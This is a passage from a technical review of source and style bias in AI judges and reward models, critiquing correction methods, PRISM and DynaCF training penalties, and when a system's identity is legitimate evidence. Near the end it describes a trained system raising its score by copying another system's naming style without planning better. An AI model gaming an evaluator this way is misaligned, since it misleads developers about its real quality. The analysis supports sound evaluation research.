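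But each model had different users with different requests. To separate the requests from the model's style, Li and colleagues kept only the first message from each user and the model's first reply. They replaced the reply with one written by the judge. The share of variance linked to the original generator fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, and they conclude that style is the main cause.

This is reasonable evidence about first replies, but first replies account for only a small part of the original 11.25%. The gap between the highest and lowest generator averages fell by only about a third, from 0.147 to 0.096, so the requests still mattered. Giving every model the same requests would have avoided the problem. Replacing the last few messages of a whole conversation did not help either, as the generator's share stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%.

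Li and colleagues also standardised each real conversation's score within its generator family and conversation type, then rescaled it to match the judge's own family. The corrected score was 90% of the original plus 10% of the rescaled one. This raised each judge's AUC for telling tests from real use by 0.03 to 0.07, bringing it closer to the AUC with conversations from the judge's own family only.

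Some of this gain may be an artefact. Each original score is an average of at most five yes-or-no answers, so many conversations tie, and the correction changes only the scores of real conversations. A real conversation that scored 1.0 might drop to 0.99, below a test conversation that also scored 1.0. The AUC would then count the pair as fully correct instead of half correct, although the judge had not distinguished them.

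The method would also be risky for scores that measure quality. Giving every system the same average score makes sense if the true averages are equal, but otherwise it would remove real differences in quality. A crossed study of quality needs an independent measure, such as test results or blinded human ratings, to show how large the generator effect should be.

### Penalties during training

Training penalties are meant to reduce the bias without requiring different data. ODIN, a 2024 method, penalises a reward model's quality score for correlating with length. Yang and colleagues extended the penalty to the source prior, which requires knowing the source of every training example.

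PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, handles several suspected shortcuts together. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, its loss is essentially

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

$\Phi_j$ is a suspected shortcut feature, such as length. $K$ measures how similar the two answers are in these features, from nearly 0 for very different answers to 1 for identical ones. $\lambda_1$ sets the extra lead that PRISM requires when the answers are similar, and $\lambda_2$ sets the penalty on correlation with the features. Neither exceeds 0.1, so the extra lead is at most 0.1, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.5% under the Bradley–Terry model.

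On RewardBench, PRISM averaged 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model, Llama 3 8B. On RM-Bench, its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or agreement with the user. But on the hard cases, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, PRISM scored the better answer higher only 46.9% of the time, slightly below chance. Several reward models without PRISM did better, the best reaching 53.0%. Evidently, style can still cause errors on individual pairs when its correlation with reward over the whole dataset is near zero.

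The choice of features to penalise can also cause problems. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers for helpfulness and other attributes, and included these ratings among the features to penalise. Helpfulness is part of quality for most chat models, so penalising it strongly would work against the purpose of the reward model.

Adding the source prior to such a list would not guarantee that the reward is independent of the source. Suppose three systems with win rates of 20%, 50% and 80% receive average rewards of 1, 0 and 1. The correlation between reward and win rate is zero, but the reward model still gives higher rewards to the first and third systems than to the second. Comparing each system's average reward with its measured quality would reveal this dependence.

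During training, *DynaCF* (2026) alters answers in ways that should preserve their meaning and measures how much the reward gap changes, so it doesn't need a numerical score for every shortcut. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose gaps change most, and the paper reports more robust preferences as a result. The method would miss any source cue that its alterations leave intact. If most pairs depend on the same cue, reducing their weight could also leave little to learn from.

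### When the source is legitimate evidence

There is a reasonable objection to all of this. If A's plans work twice as often as B's, knowing who wrote a plan helps to predict whether it works, and an evaluator that ignores this information will make worse predictions. Probability theory supports the objection. When evidence from the content is equally informative for both systems,

$$\text{odds of being correct} = \text{odds for the source} \times \text{strength of the content evidence}$$

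Before anyone reads the plans, the odds that a plan works are 4 to 1 for A (80%) and 2 to 3 for B (40%). If a plan then passes a check that correct plans pass four times as often as incorrect ones, the probability that it works rises to 94% for A and 73% for B, so it would be a mistake to give both plans the same probability.

This is useful when the systems are known and unchanged, and someone needs to know how likely a particular output is to be correct. A reviewer with time to check 100 of the 200 plans would find 60 of the 80 incorrect ones by checking all of B's, but only about 40 by choosing at random. Durant et al. and Scantlebury et al. both accept that learned biases can help with molecules and proteins like those in the training data.

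The argument fails when the evaluator has to choose the best of several outputs from one system, which is one of the main uses of verifiers and reward models. The source is then the same for every candidate and can't affect their order. If A writes four plans for a task, an evaluator that uses only the source picks a working one 80% of the time, no better than chance. If the plans succeed or fail independently, a perfect evaluator would pick a working one 99.8% of the time. For B, the figures are 40% and 87%.

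New systems are also a problem. They have no record, so the evaluator can only treat them like the known systems they resemble, which is how C's poor plans came to score 0.8. Old systems can also change. If B's developers improved it until 90% of its plans worked, an evaluator that relied on B's naming scheme would still score them at 0.4. Comparing systems with that evaluator would partly repeat the results of earlier comparisons, so developers would be slow to detect the improvements they most want to measure.

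The consequences are worse when developers train a system to raise its score. B could double its score by copying A's node names, even if still only 40% of its plans worked. Copying names is much easier than planning better, so training would probably produce this change first. Names were linked to quality in the original data only because nobody had yet rewarded systems for their node names.

Developers can keep most of the benefit by training the evaluator to judge content, then combining its score with the system's record using the formula above. They look up the record by the system's verified name, so a system can't change which record it gets by altering its style. Developers can update the record when a system changes, and leave it out when they choose among one system's outputs or train against the score. This method works only to the extent that the content score is independent of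 the source. If the score still favours A's style, adding A's record counts the same advantage twice.
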